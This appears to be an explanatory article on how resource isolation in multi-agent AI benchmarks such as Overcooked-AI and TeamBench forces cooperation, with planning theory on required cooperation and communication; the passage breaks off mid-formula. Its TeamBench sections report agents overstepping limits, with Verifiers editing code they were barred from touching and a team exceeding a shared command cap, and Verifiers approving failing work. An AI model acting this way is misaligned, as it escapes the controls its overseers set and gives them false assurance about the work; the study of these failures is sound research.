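# Resource isolation between AI agents: how it forces them to communicate, and what it shows about their ability to cooperate

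## Teams of AI agents and the divided kitchen

Resource isolation is a way of designing tests of whether AI agents can work together. Each agent can reach only some of the tools, materials or permissions the task needs, and has to get the rest through its partners. The tests often take place in simulated kitchens and other games. The design grew out of criticism of earlier tests, in which a team could score highly even if one agent did all the work.

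Most of the agents in these tests are built on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. A language model reads a description of the situation and outputs an action or a message. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent as a loop. The agent keeps a history that starts with the task instructions. The model reads the history and picks an action, such as a web search or a command to pick up an onion. The environment returns a result, the program adds the action and result to the history, and the model reads it again. A single-agent system has one such loop, however many tools it can use. A multi-agent system has several, and they exchange messages or write to a shared memory. An agent has to condense what it has found into a message or memory entry before another can use it, and the paper calls the resulting overhead a "coordination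 tax".

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. In the benchmarks relevant here, the agents share a goal, and the team succeeds or fails as a whole. The usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks that the team finishes. For example, *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game. A small program for each task checks the state of the game at the end, and a run counts as a success only if it meets every criterion. The best of the four models compared finished 52.0% of the tasks.

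### Overcooked-AI

The kitchen that later designers divided comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which studied how well AI agents work with people. Mixed teams of humans and AI had already done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but the researchers noted that the advantage may have come from the AI's individual skill more than from coordination. They therefore built the game now known as Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial game Overcooked in which coordination is hard.

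Two cooks stand on a small grid. Dispensers give out onions and dishes without limit. A cook carries an onion to a pot, and when the pot holds three onions the soup cooks for 20 timesteps. Somebody then has to fetch a dish, put the soup in it and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns 20 points, and both cooks get the same reward whoever did the carrying. At each timestep a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it, which includes putting an object down on a counter. That makes six actions, and none of them is talking. (The agents of 2019 were small neural networks trained on the game itself. Language models came to it later.)

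The game has five floor plans, or layouts. The last column gives Carroll and colleagues' rough estimate of the reward one person could earn alone in a game of about 1,200 timesteps.

| Layout | Floor plan | Can one cook make and serve a soup alone? | Rough solo reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room where the cooks easily collide | Yes | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas, each with everything a soup needs, at different distances | Yes | 280 |
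| Coordination Ring | A loop on which the cooks get in each other's way | Yes | 150 |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop, where passing onions over the counter saves the walk | Yes | 180 |
| Forced Coordination | Two separate areas, each with part of what a soup needs | No | 160 |

Carroll and colleagues used the solo figures to filter the games they collected between pairs of people, discarding pairs who scored lower than one person might have scored alone. A lone cook can't serve anything in Forced Coordination, so its figure of 160 can't be an ordinary solo score and is best read as a rough cut-off. The other four figures are useful baselines, though. In Cramped Room, the figure is 220 points, or eleven soups, so a pair that serves eleven soups has done no better than one competent cook could have done alone.

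In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can complete the whole cooking process in its own area, as *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) explains. The layout is easy to misread because it also has a barrier between the cooks.

In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onion and dish dispensers, the other has the pots and the serving area, and a counter runs between them. The first cook puts each object on the counter and the second picks it up, so every soup takes at least four handovers, one for each of three onions and a dish. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests that this is hard to learn because the cook with the dispensers gets no reward for its onions until the other cook has learned to use them.

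### When one cook is enough

Four years after Overcooked-AI, *MindAgent* (Gong, Huang et al., 2023) tested language models in a much more complex kitchen. Its game, CuisineWorld, has 27 ingredients, 33 dishes and eight kinds of cooking tool. Orders keep arriving and expire if nobody fills them in time. The main result is a "collaboration score", which is the number of orders completed divided by the number completed or failed, averaged over five rates of incoming orders.

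This score would be just as easy to compute for a kitchen with one cook. Every cook in CuisineWorld can reach every location at any time, and the easiest dish, tuna sashimi, requires only chopping some tuna. One model observes the whole kitchen and issues a command to each cook at every step, so the cooks decide nothing for themselves, and Gong and colleagues treat the game mathematically as a decision problem for a single agent. When GPT-4 issued the commands, the average score was 0.673 with two cooks, 0.694 with three and 0.692 with four. Gong and colleagues also ran a separate study with twelve human players, in which they compared the "team collaboration success rate" across conditions that included a person cooking alone.

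CuisineWorld mainly tests how well a model can schedule many agents at once, and none of this makes it a bad test of that. It does make "collaboration" a generous word for the result. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Collab-Overcooked* that a single agent can complete many of CuisineWorld's tasks. Of the seven earlier benchmarks they compared, including CuisineWorld, six did not force the agents to collaborate at all and the seventh did so only in part.

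The original Overcooked-AI has the same weakness outside Forced Coordination. One player can finish the soup while the other idles, and Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who is Helping Whom?* that the reward can be much the same as if the two had worked together. Carroll and colleagues noticed something similar in the first experiments. In Asymmetric Advantages, an agent trained alongside a model that imitated human play left most of the hard work to its partner when it started from one of the two positions.

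Outside games, too, a task can be long and difficult without requiring cooperation. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 tasks from each of three hard benchmarks that researchers often use to showcase multi-agent systems: GAIA, which sets questions for a general assistant, SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets jobs at a computer's command line. In GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, 98% of the sampled tasks were a single piece of work or mainly a chain of steps that one worker would do in order. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 the figure was 74%, and only 22% of the tasks clearly had separate strands that depended on each other.

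A team of agents can also outperform a single agent simply because it does more computing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that any system with enough computing power can raise its task success, so a better score doesn't show whether the agents coordinated. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controls for this by giving single agents and teams the same limit on "thinking" text, using questions whose answers require putting several facts together. A single agent matched or beat five kinds of team, across three families of models, unless something interfered with its use of the material it was given.

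Teamwork sometimes improves performance a lot. Kim and colleagues held tools, instructions and computing budget constant across 260 set-ups and found that the effect of adding agents ranged from an 80.8% gain on financial analysis to a 70.0% loss on planning in a game. Extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent already got more than about 45% of the tasks right. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents that threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a general law. Still, it suggests that as models improve, adding agents will hurt performance on more tasks.

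To measure cooperation, it is therefore useful to compare the team's score with a solo baseline, the score of one agent that has every resource and all the information. If the team does no better, its success is weak evidence of cooperation. Even if it does better, the reason may only be that it had more agents to do the work.

### Dividing the kitchen

One response is to write tasks whose parts depend on each other. Chen and colleagues did this in MAC-Bench, which has 48 business and software tasks in which one strand of work feeds another or changes something that another relies on. Each system decides how to organise the work, so a single agent may do all the strands. They ran each system on two language models, and both times the single agent made more progress than three of the four multi-agent systems. With GPT-6 Luna it scored 17.7 out of 100, against 22.6 for the best team and less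 than 10 for each of the others. No system completed more than 6.25% of the tasks, so the ranking deserves some caution. It still seems safe to conclude that making the parts of a task interdependent doesn't make agents need each other if one agent has access to all of them.

Another response is to leave the task open and examine who did what. Shu and colleagues worry that a task can succeed while one agent does everything and the others idle, so they trace back from the final success to the actions that made it possible and report those as a share of all the team's actions. The best model averaged 0.320, but failed runs count as zero and it failed 48% of its tasks, so the share in its successful runs must have averaged about 0.6. Shu and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they read the score as less than a third of actions contributing.

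The third response is to take resources away from the agents, which Shu and colleagues also do. In one of their tasks, ten agents have to equip a band of fighters. Miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge the weapons. No agent has the skills and materials for the whole chain. Sun and colleagues had named this approach "resource isolation" in February 2025, when they based a benchmark for language models on the Forced Coordination kitchen.

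The idea is older than AI teams. According to *History*, by the psychologist Elliot Aronson, he and his students introduced the "jigsaw" method in newly desegregated schools in Austin, Texas, in 1971. Each child in a small group learned one part of Eleanor Roosevelt's life and had to teach it to the others before an exam. Under the rules on the method's website, The Jigsaw Classroom, pupils have direct access only to their own segment, so the method divides information rather than physical items like the kitchen's onions and pots.

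### Communication, coordination, cooperation

People use these three words almost interchangeably when they talk about teams, but a divided kitchen can require one without the others.

Communication is passing information to a partner, as when a cook at the pots tells the other "two onions in, one to go." Overcooked-AI has no action for sending such a message, although a cook may learn something from watching where the other walks. The versions for language models add a message channel.

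Coordination is fitting one's actions to a partner's so that the joint plan works, including when the partner or the situation changes. It can fail in Coordination Ring, where players move round a loop without talking to each other. Carroll and colleagues trained some agents only with copies of themselves, and for any given part of the job these agents usually expected traffic to run one way round the loop. People go either way, and when someone came from the other direction, the agents kept walking into them until the person stepped aside. An agent trained with a model of human play did better. When it carried onions to the pots, it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen.

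Cooperation is acting to advance a shared goal, and it takes both the skill to coordinate and the willingness to help. If the cook with the dispensers in Forced Coordination is holding the last onion the pot needs, knows this, and still doesn't put it on the counter, it lacks willingness rather than skill. Overcooked-AI gives a cook no reason to do this, because the reward is shared and withholding the onion loses both cooks the same 20 points. A kitchen with a shared reward is therefore a fairly good test of skill but shows very little about willingness.

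Success in Forced Coordination may not even show that the agents are skilled at cooperating. Making a soup requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter, but it doesn't require either cook to pay attention to the other. A cook that repeatedly puts out those items can do well with a partner that picks up whatever appears, and each could treat the other as kitchen equipment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as peers with their own goals. Dividing the kitchen rules out the possibility that one cook earned the score alone, but not the possibility that each cook treated the other as equipment.

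## When a task cannot be done alone

In Forced Coordination, a glance at the floor plan shows that one cook can't serve a soup alone. When a kitchen has more tools and longer recipes, a designer can easily overlook a way for one cook to do everything. Planning research, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, has an exact definition of a task that needs more than one agent. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) introduced it in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* because researchers kept writing planners for several agents without first asking whether the problems required them.

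### Required cooperation

Zhang and Kambhampati write a planning problem for several agents as ⟨V, Φ, I, G⟩. V is a set of variables describing the world, such as where the onion is. Φ is the set of agents, each with its own list of actions. I is the initial state and G is the goal. Every action has conditions that must hold before an agent can perform it, and effects on the variables. A plan is a list of actions, each labeled with the agent that performs it. The agents act one at a time and actions take no time, so cooks cannot collide in this model.

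A problem is *k-agent solvable* if some group of k agents can reach the goal using only their own actions, that is, if ⟨V, Φₖ, I, G⟩ has a solution for some Φₖ ⊆ Φ with |Φₖ| = k. A problem has *required cooperation* if it is solvable but not 1-agent solvable.

A task requires cooperation if the agents can finish it together but none of them can finish it alone. The second condition can be tested by checking whether each agent can finish with all the others removed. Baking a pie in a kitchen without an oven doesn't require cooperation, because the agents can't do it even together. If just one agent can finish alone, the task doesn't require cooperation, even if the other agents can't finish without that one.

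"Cooperation" means less here than it does in ordinary speech, because the definition only concerns whose actions the plan contains. In a revision under the same title, Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016) separate the agents that carry out a plan from the agents that make it. A problem can require cooperation between two cooks even if a central planner, like the language model in CuisineWorld, makes the whole plan and the cooks decide nothing.

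Detecting required cooperation is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class. One of them is deciding whether a single agent has any plan that reaches its goal, and Zhang and Kambhampati proved that detecting required cooperation is at least as hard.

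Any method for detecting required cooperation can also determine whether a single-agent problem has a solution. Suppose a helper is added to the problem, and its only action achieves the goal at once but needs something that only the first agent can provide, and can provide immediately. The two agents can finish in two steps, and the helper can't finish alone, so cooperation is required exactly when the first agent can't solve the original problem by itself. Detecting required cooperation is also no harder than single-agent planning, because one can test the agents one after another.

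This result is about the worst case. The kitchens in AI benchmarks are small enough that a designer can usually check them by listing who can do what. A computer with a command line is closer to the worst case, because an agent can combine commands in ways that nobody listed.

### Different tools are not enough

Agents can differ in three ways that may lead to required cooperation. The same variable may have different possible values for each agent. Two delivery trucks both have a location, for example, but each can only be in its own city. An agent may lack a variable that others have, like a planetary rover with no camera. Agents may also be capable of different actions. A plane can fly and a truck can't, so a parcel going from one city to an address away from the airport in another city needs both.

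Giving two agents different tools does not show that they need each other, because the task may not require both. If the parcel only has to cross town, for example, the truck can deliver it without the plane.

Agents with the same abilities can also need each other, because a task may require them to be in different places at the same time. In Zhang and Kambhampati's example, two thieves are in a room with a diamond and want to get it into the next room. Taking the diamond locks the door between the rooms, and the switch that unlocks it is in the next room. A lone thief who takes the diamond is trapped with it. Two thieves can succeed if one goes into the next room first and unlocks the door after the other has taken the diamond.

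The example contains what the paper calls a causal loop, because moving the diamond depends on the door and taking the diamond changes the door. The other reason identical agents may need each other is that an agent can't freely return to an earlier state. If two parcels are waiting at A, one for B and one for C, and both roads out of A are one-way, delivering both takes two trucks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot with too little battery power to finish alone. They prove that when identical agents face neither obstacle, any one of them can solve a solvable problem alone.

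### Four steps to a soup

Suppose two cooks are making a pumpkin soup that takes four steps: cut, bake, boil and serve. A whole pumpkin lies on a counter that both can reach. The cook on the left has a cutting board, and the cook on the right has an oven, a pot and the serving hatch.

The left cook can cut the pumpkin but has nowhere to bake it. The right cook can't start, because the recipe calls for cut pumpkin and there is no cutting board on that side. Together they can finish with one handover, in which the left cook cuts the pumpkin and puts it back on the counter for the right cook, who does the rest. The problem is 2-agent solvable but not 1-agent solvable, so it is a case of required cooperation.

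Now add one spare tool.

| Kitchen | Left cook alone | Right cook alone | Cooperation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Cuts, then gets stuck | Can't start | Yes |
| Spare oven on the left | Cuts and bakes, then gets stuck | Can't start | Yes |
| Spare cutting board on the right | Cuts, then gets stuck | Serves the soup | No |

The spare oven doesn't make the left cook less dependent, because the left cook still has no pot. With the spare cutting board, the right cook no longer needs the left cook, though the left cook still needs the right. The cooks still have different tools, and they may still usually make the soup by passing cut pumpkin over the counter, but a high score would no longer show that both of them had contributed.

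A simple chain like this one cannot be done alone if no single agent has access to every step. This also depends on the recipe, so in a benchmark with many dishes, each dish needs to be checked. In the original kitchen, a salad that only needs cutting and serving would still require both cooks, while an already cut pumpkin would need only the right one.

Even in test problems designed by specialists, one agent could often do the task alone. Zhang and colleagues found that most domains in a 2015 competition for multi-agent planners needed several agents only for efficiency. They warn that someone could build a very fast "multi-agent" planner that only solves problems one agent could handle.

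### The super agent as a control

Zhang and Kambhampati define a *super agent* as a single agent that combines all the variables, values and actions of the team. In the divided kitchen, this is one cook with both cooks' tools, who can cut, bake, boil and serve without a handover. The super agent can solve any problem in which differences between the agents are the only reason cooperation is required. It can't steal the diamond, because combining two identical thieves gives one thief with no added abilities.

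Zhang and colleagues later renamed the super agent the "transformer agent" because it can turn into any member of the team, using one set of abilities at a time. The name has nothing to do with the transformer networks behind language models. The researchers also added that one such agent suffices if the original agents can meet in some shared state, as a plane and a truck can at an airport. If the cooks in a kitchen can never stand in the same place, an experimenter who wants a working super agent has to give it the tools and also open a door in the counter.

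The merged agent is also useful for planning. Zhang and colleagues' program first solves a problem for one transformer agent, then divides the plan among the real agents. It solved 51 of 52 large problems within the half-hour limit, while a strong competitor solved 41.

In an experiment with language models, the super agent is the solo baseline, with the same model and the same task as the team. If two agents fail to make the soup and the super agent fails too, the recipe may be too hard for the model, and the team's failure is weak evidence about cooperation. If the super agent succeeds, the division is the likely cause of the team's failure. Running each agent alone with only its own half of the kitchen is also useful, because an agent that succeeds this way has found a route that the designer overlooked.

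In theory, a super agent that can reach everything never does worse than the team, since it can follow any plan the team can follow. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gives a related argument from information theory. A message between agents is made from what the sender knows, so it can lose information about the original material but can't add any. In practice, a language model may still do worse as a super agent because it has longer instructions to read and more choices to make, so the solo baseline is a reference point that the team may exceed.

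It's also easy to make the baseline too weak. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single agent that answered once. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent got several independent attempts. For example, in one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A majority vote over five answers, without any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time.

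Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting a team with a gain only after comparing it with a baseline that used at least as much computing. A baseline that used no more computing than the team and did equally well is enough to reject the gain. The rule also applies to divided tasks, even though extra attempts can't replace a missing oven, because two agents usually make more model calls than one.

A comparison between one agent and several should also change only the number of agents. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents write different parts of the same small program without talking to each other. One was told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, which are incompatible formats. With full specifications, the pair's combined code passed 58.2% of its tests, against 88.6% for a single agent. But the single agent could also see the code that set up the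 shared data, which the pair couldn't. In a further experiment that varied this access separately, coordination accounted for 16 percentage points of the loss and the missing information for 11. Because the pair was deliberately given conflicting instructions, even the 16 points may overstate the loss for an ordinary pair.

*CooperBench* (2026) uses a simpler control. Two agents each add a feature to the same software, and in the solo baseline, one agent is assigned both features. Cooperation is optional in these tasks, however.

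### TeamBench

TeamBench uses both kinds of control, a single agent with all the resources and a single agent with only some of them. A group led by Yubin Kim, the first author of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, released it in May 2026. Most of its 851 task templates are bugs from public software projects, and the designers wrote 161 others so that teamwork would matter.

Each team has a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier. Each agent runs in its own container, a sealed compartment of a computer with its own files. The container leaves out any folder the agent's role may not open, so the agent can't get round the rule with a command.

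| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full specification | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read a short brief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edit the code | No | Yes | No |
| Run commands | No | Yes | No |
| Sign off the result | No | No | Yes |

The Planner reads the requirements and sends instructions, the Executor does the work, and the Verifier inspects it and writes a file with the verdict "pass" or "fail". A fixed program then grades the result, giving a partial score between 0 and 1 based on the share of checks that succeed.

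This division combines information asymmetry with resource isolation. Only the Executor can change the code and only the Verifier can sign it off, so a pass with a valid sign-off needs both. The Planner may not be needed, because an Executor can sometimes guess what the specification requires, and the Verifier can read the specification and send feedback. By Zhang and Kambhampati's definition, many of these tasks probably need two agents, not three.

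TeamBench runs each task under five conditions:

- Solo: one agent with the full specification and every tool.
- Restricted: one agent without the full specification.
- No Plan: the team without its Planner.
- No Eval: the team without its Verifier.
- Full: all three roles.

Solo is the super agent. The website also calls it the "oracle", and explains that this means unrestricted access, not a theoretical upper limit.

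The designers combine three of these scores in the Teamwork Necessity Index:

TNI = (S_team − S_restricted) / max(ε, S_solo − S_restricted)

S is the score in each condition, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the restricted agent scores 0.40, the solo agent 0.80 and the team 0.70. A lone agent scores 0.40 lower without the specification, and the team recovers 0.30 of that loss, so the index is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A team score of 0.80 would give an index of 1, and 0.90 would give 1.25.

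The name is a little misleading, because an index of 1 means that the team did only as well as one agent with full access, which doesn't show that the team was necessary. The index is also unstable when the specification matters little. If the restricted agent scored 0.78, the solo agent 0.80 and the team 0.84, the index would be 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, though the team is only 0.04 better than the solo agent. When the solo agent does worse than the restricted one, the denominator becomes ε and the index has no useful meaning. Six of the thirteen models on TeamBench's leaderboard have a lower average score as the solo agent than as the restricted one, so it's safer to look at the three scores themselves.

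### Roles with and without locks

Many multi-agent systems assign roles only in the prompt, the written instructions to the model. TeamBench tested whether enforcing the roles affects how often teams pass. It ran 25 tasks twice with each of three model families, once with roles assigned only in the prompts and once with the containers enforcing them. The teams passed 42.7% of the runs with prompts alone and 40.5% with enforcement, which is not a significant difference.

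Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times when only the prompt prohibited it and 72 times under enforcement, a change the pass rates don't show. A Verifier that repairs the code may well help complete the task, and a customer might be glad of that. But it spoils a test of cooperation, because one agent has taken over another's work and the final score doesn't show it.

Enforcing roles with containers didn't improve the agents' behavior in every respect. On a wider measure, the share of turns in which an agent broke some rule of its role, the rate was 6.4% without enforcement and 6.2% with it. The containers only guarantee that certain attempts fail, so a designer who wants to know whether agents keep to their roles willingly has to read the logs.

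### What the team gained

On 155 tasks with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the full team's average partial score (out of 100) was 0.5 points higher than the solo agent's, which isn't a statistically significant difference. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the 20% of tasks where the solo agent scored lowest, and about 10 points lower on the 20% where it scored highest.

TeamBench concludes that teams help when a single agent struggles. This is probably partly true, but the method exaggerates the effect because it uses the same solo score to sort the tasks and to measure the team's gain. If the solo agent happened to have a bad run, the task went into the lowest group, and any second attempt would tend to look like an improvement. A task with a solo score near zero also has little room to get worse. Repeating the solo runs, and using one set to sort the tasks and another to measure the gain,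 would show how much of the pattern remains.

Two tasks show how a team can help or hurt. In one, a project in three programming languages won't build, and only the specification gives the correct arrangement of files. The restricted agent chose a wrong arrangement and scored 0.10. The solo agent could read the specification but spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the project, and scored 0.45. The team scored 1.00, after the Planner relayed the crucial instruction and the Verifier rejected two faulty attempts. The designers report an index of 2.00 for this task, though their formula gives about 2.6. In the other task, a bug in the web framework Django, the solo agent scored 0.25 and a team without a Verifier scored 0.33. With a Verifier, the team's score fell to 0.25, because the Verifier demanded an extra safeguard and the Executor broke a working test while adding it.

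The leaderboard, which covers 90 tasks, is harder to interpret. The full team beat the solo agent for seven of the thirteen models, all seven older than the current generation. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 12.2% of the tasks alone and 28.9% as a team, but a single restricted Haiku agent without the specification passed 31.1%. The Planner's knowledge can't explain the team's gain, because an agent without that knowledge also beat the solo score. It seems more likely that something held the solo score down.

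Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, found one such thing in TeamBench's published runs. Across six models and 28 tasks, teams scored 35.4% under the standard grading, and solo agents with full information scored 15.9%. Most of the gap arose because the solo agents often failed to write the sign-off file, which is the Verifier's job in a team. When Heng stopped penalizing this omission, teams scored 36.0% and solo agents 31.1%, and the difference was no longer significant. The leaderboard already accepts otherwise correct work without a sign-off, so Haiku's low solo score may have a further cause.

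The comparison also gives the team more computing. According to TeamBench's website, a team makes two to three times as many model calls as the solo agent, and a comparison with equal computing is still to come. The designers tried telling the solo agent to plan first or to work in two phases, and neither helped. They take this as evidence that better prompts can't reproduce the team's benefit. That may be right, but it doesn't show how the solo agent would do with as many calls as the team. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the team's gains remain unproven, while the solo agent's wins on the easier tasks count in full because it used less computing.

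In a small comparison, Heng gave an ordinary team and a solo agent equal budgets on three hard TeamBench tasks, using GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model. Over 15 runs each, the team averaged a partial score of 0.82 and the solo agent 0.87, and neither passed a task completely. One task allowed 20 commands for the whole team, and no agent was in charge of this shared limit. The team broke it in all five runs, issuing 57 to 72 commands, while the solo agent never did. When the team was shown a running count, it still broke the limit four times in five runs. The violations stopped only when the program refused the twenty-first command.

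The strongest evidence for teams in TeamBench comes from five tasks in which only the Planner has a program for analysing code, such as a security scanner, and must tell the Executor what the program finds. Across three Gemini models, teams scored 60.6%, compared with 44.9% for teams without the analysis and 36.7% for solo agents. Five tasks can give only a hint, but the result fits the idea that dividing specialised tools between agents can help.

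### Lost instructions and lenient checks

Isolation makes the Executor depend on the Planner, but it doesn't ensure that the Planner's information carries over into the Executor's work. On average, only 21% of the task-relevant specification terms in the Planner's output also appeared in the Executor's work. This measure counts wording, so the Executor may have acted on more of the information than the figure suggests. Still, adding a Planner to a team without one raised the average partial score by only 2.4 points.

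The designers also found that teams gained less on tasks where the specification mattered more, with a correlation of −0.45 over 472 model-task pairs. One would expect the opposite if the Planner's knowledge were the source of the benefit. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures use the solo score. They measured the importance of the specification as the solo score minus the restricted score, and the gain as the team score minus the solo score. A lucky solo run raises the first number and lowers the second, which produces a negative correlation even if the two are unrelated.

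Verifiers were too lenient. The designers tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles. When the Verifier gave a verdict on work that failed the grader, it approved the work 49.4% of the time, from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Verifiers rejected only 6.6% of the good work.

These figures leave out 942 of the 2,025 runs, which ended without a valid sign-off. If a missing sign-off counts as a rejection, the share of failing work that got approval drops to 22.3%. That is a fairer measure of how often the team approves bad work, but not of the Verifiers' judgement, because it counts crashes and timeouts as rejections. The design also makes the Verifiers' job difficult, because they can't run the code and have to rely on reading it and on the Executor's own test logs.

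Whether the Verifier helps depends on the measure. Removing it didn't lower the average partial score in the designers' tests with Gemini 3 Flash, but it lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points in Heng's reanalysis of six models.

A pilot study used the same division of roles with 18 people over 40 sessions. People working alone took a median of 11 minutes. Teams of three took 26 minutes and spent much of their effort finding out what the others knew. When one person worked with two AI agents, the median session lasted three minutes and contained two actions, typically a quick approval.

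After the team sessions, participants mostly blamed time pressure (17 of 32 questionnaires) and information missing across roles (14). Only four cited missed verification. Yet the human Verifiers had approved all eleven submissions, and none passed every check when the designers regraded them. Some of those failures may be due to the grading software, which couldn't fully reproduce the original set-up, and several submissions were close to complete. The teams also had harder tasks than the people working alone, so the study can't show whether working in a team or alone is better.

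## Why needing to exchange things is not yet needing to talk

A task can require agents to cooperate without requiring them to talk. In the pumpkin kitchen, the right cook has to get cut pumpkin from the left cook, but it can see the counter and knows the recipe, so neither has to say anything. They would have to talk only if one of them needed a fact that it could neither see nor work out.

A designer can therefore use resource isolation alone, information asymmetry alone (where one agent has relevant knowledge that another lacks), or both. The table shows what two cooks with a common goal need in each combination.

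| | Shared information | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled resources | Handovers: no. Messages: no. Both cooks can reach everything and both see the order. | Handovers: no. Messages: sometimes. One cook has read the order, and only the other knows about the diner's allergy. |
| Isolated resources | Handovers: yes. Messages: no. One cook has the onions, the other has the pots, and both see the whole kitchen. | Handovers: yes. Messages: usually. The cook at the pots sees the order, and the cook with the ingredients doesn't. |

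When resources are pooled, a cook who has read the order can make the dish alone, so private information doesn't by itself force anyone to talk. The allergy changes this because neither cook knows enough to make the right meal. The lower-right entry is only "usually" because cooks can sometimes convey information by moving objects, or do without it by guessing.

Forced Coordination belongs in the lower left, and trained agents play it without a message channel. Collab-Overcooked combines both devices and belongs in the lower right.

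### When every agent sees everything

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and a function P that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, described a version for several agents who all receive the same reward. In this multi-agent Markov decision process, every agent sees the current state. Each action is a joint action (a₁, …, aₙ), with one component per agent.

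Suppose π* is the best joint policy, a rule that assigns a joint action to every state. A super agent would follow π* by itself, but a team can also follow it without anyone giving orders. If every agent knows S, A, P and R, each can compute the same π*, look up π*(s) for the state s that it sees, and carry out its own part of the joint action. In the pumpkin kitchen, both cooks work out that the left one should cut while the right one waits, so the right cook would learn nothing new if the left cook announced "I'll cut."

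This breaks down when two plans are equally good. For example, two cooks might be at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for only one. The team does equally well whichever cook goes first, but if both go they collide, and if both wait nothing gets done. If each cook picks a plan at random, their choices will conflict half the time. Both see the whole kitchen and have calculated correctly, but neither knows which plan the other has picked.

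Boutilier discussed two remedies. One is a convention imposed in advance, such as "the lower-numbered cook goes first". It has to refer to some difference between the agents, because two copies of the same program with the same view and no numbers could both go, or both wait, forever. The other remedy is learning, where agents clash repeatedly until they settle on a habit that works. The agents that Carroll and colleagues trained with copies of themselves learned such a habit in Coordination Ring, but it failed when a person came round the loop the other way. A message like "you first" would also settle who goes first, with no earlier agreement, and it needs to carry only one yes-or-no choice.

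So a team can do without messages if every agent sees the full state, knows the goal and knows which joint plan the team is following. For example, a cook who sees all the pots and counters but hasn't read the order still doesn't know what to make.

### When each agent sees only a part

The usual model for private observations is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent receives its own observations, which may reveal only part of the state, and must choose its actions based on its own observation history. The agents can no longer rely on doing the same calculation separately, because they start from different facts. A cook who knows the best action for every state still has to guess which state the kitchen is in and which state the other cook thinks it is in.

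Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to this model. At each step the agents observe, send messages, update their beliefs and act. Messages change only the agents' beliefs, not the kitchen, and sending them may reduce the team's reward. Pynadath and Tambe then asked how hard it is to decide whether any policy earns the team at least a given reward.

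| What the agents observe | Kitchen example | Can messages help? | Difficulty with no messages | Difficulty with free messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent observes the whole state | An open kitchen with the order on the wall | No | P | P |
| The agents observe the whole state only between them | Each cook sees one half | Yes | NEXP | P |
| Even together, the agents miss something | Each cook sees one half, and nobody can see inside the oven | Yes | NEXP | PSPACE |
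| No agent observes anything | Both cooks work in the dark with no feedback | No | NP | NP |

The entries on the right are complexity classes, and each problem is among the hardest in its class. P contains problems that a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which here is mainly the number of states. For the hardest problems in NEXP, no polynomial-time method exists. NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find.

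Messages are useless in the open kitchen, where every cook already sees everything, and in the dark kitchen, where no cook sees anything. They can help a lot when each cook sees only part of the kitchen. If two cooks each see one half and can describe it to each other without penalty, the team can plan like one agent who sees everything, and the complexity of planning falls from NEXP to P.

Pynadath and Tambe also proved that when messages are free, no policy does better than reporting every observation. The proof compares full sharing with any other way of communicating, including silence or lying. Agents who share all their observations can work out which messages they would have received under the other policy, so they can act as they would have then and do at least as well. The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors, that the agents remember everything, and that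 they all know the same model of the task and know that the others know it.

Real messages take time, and they make a language model's history longer. An earlier system by Tambe, called STEAM, had a simple rule for deciding when a message is worth its cost. An agent that sees that the team has reached its goal announces this if

τ · C_mt > C_c

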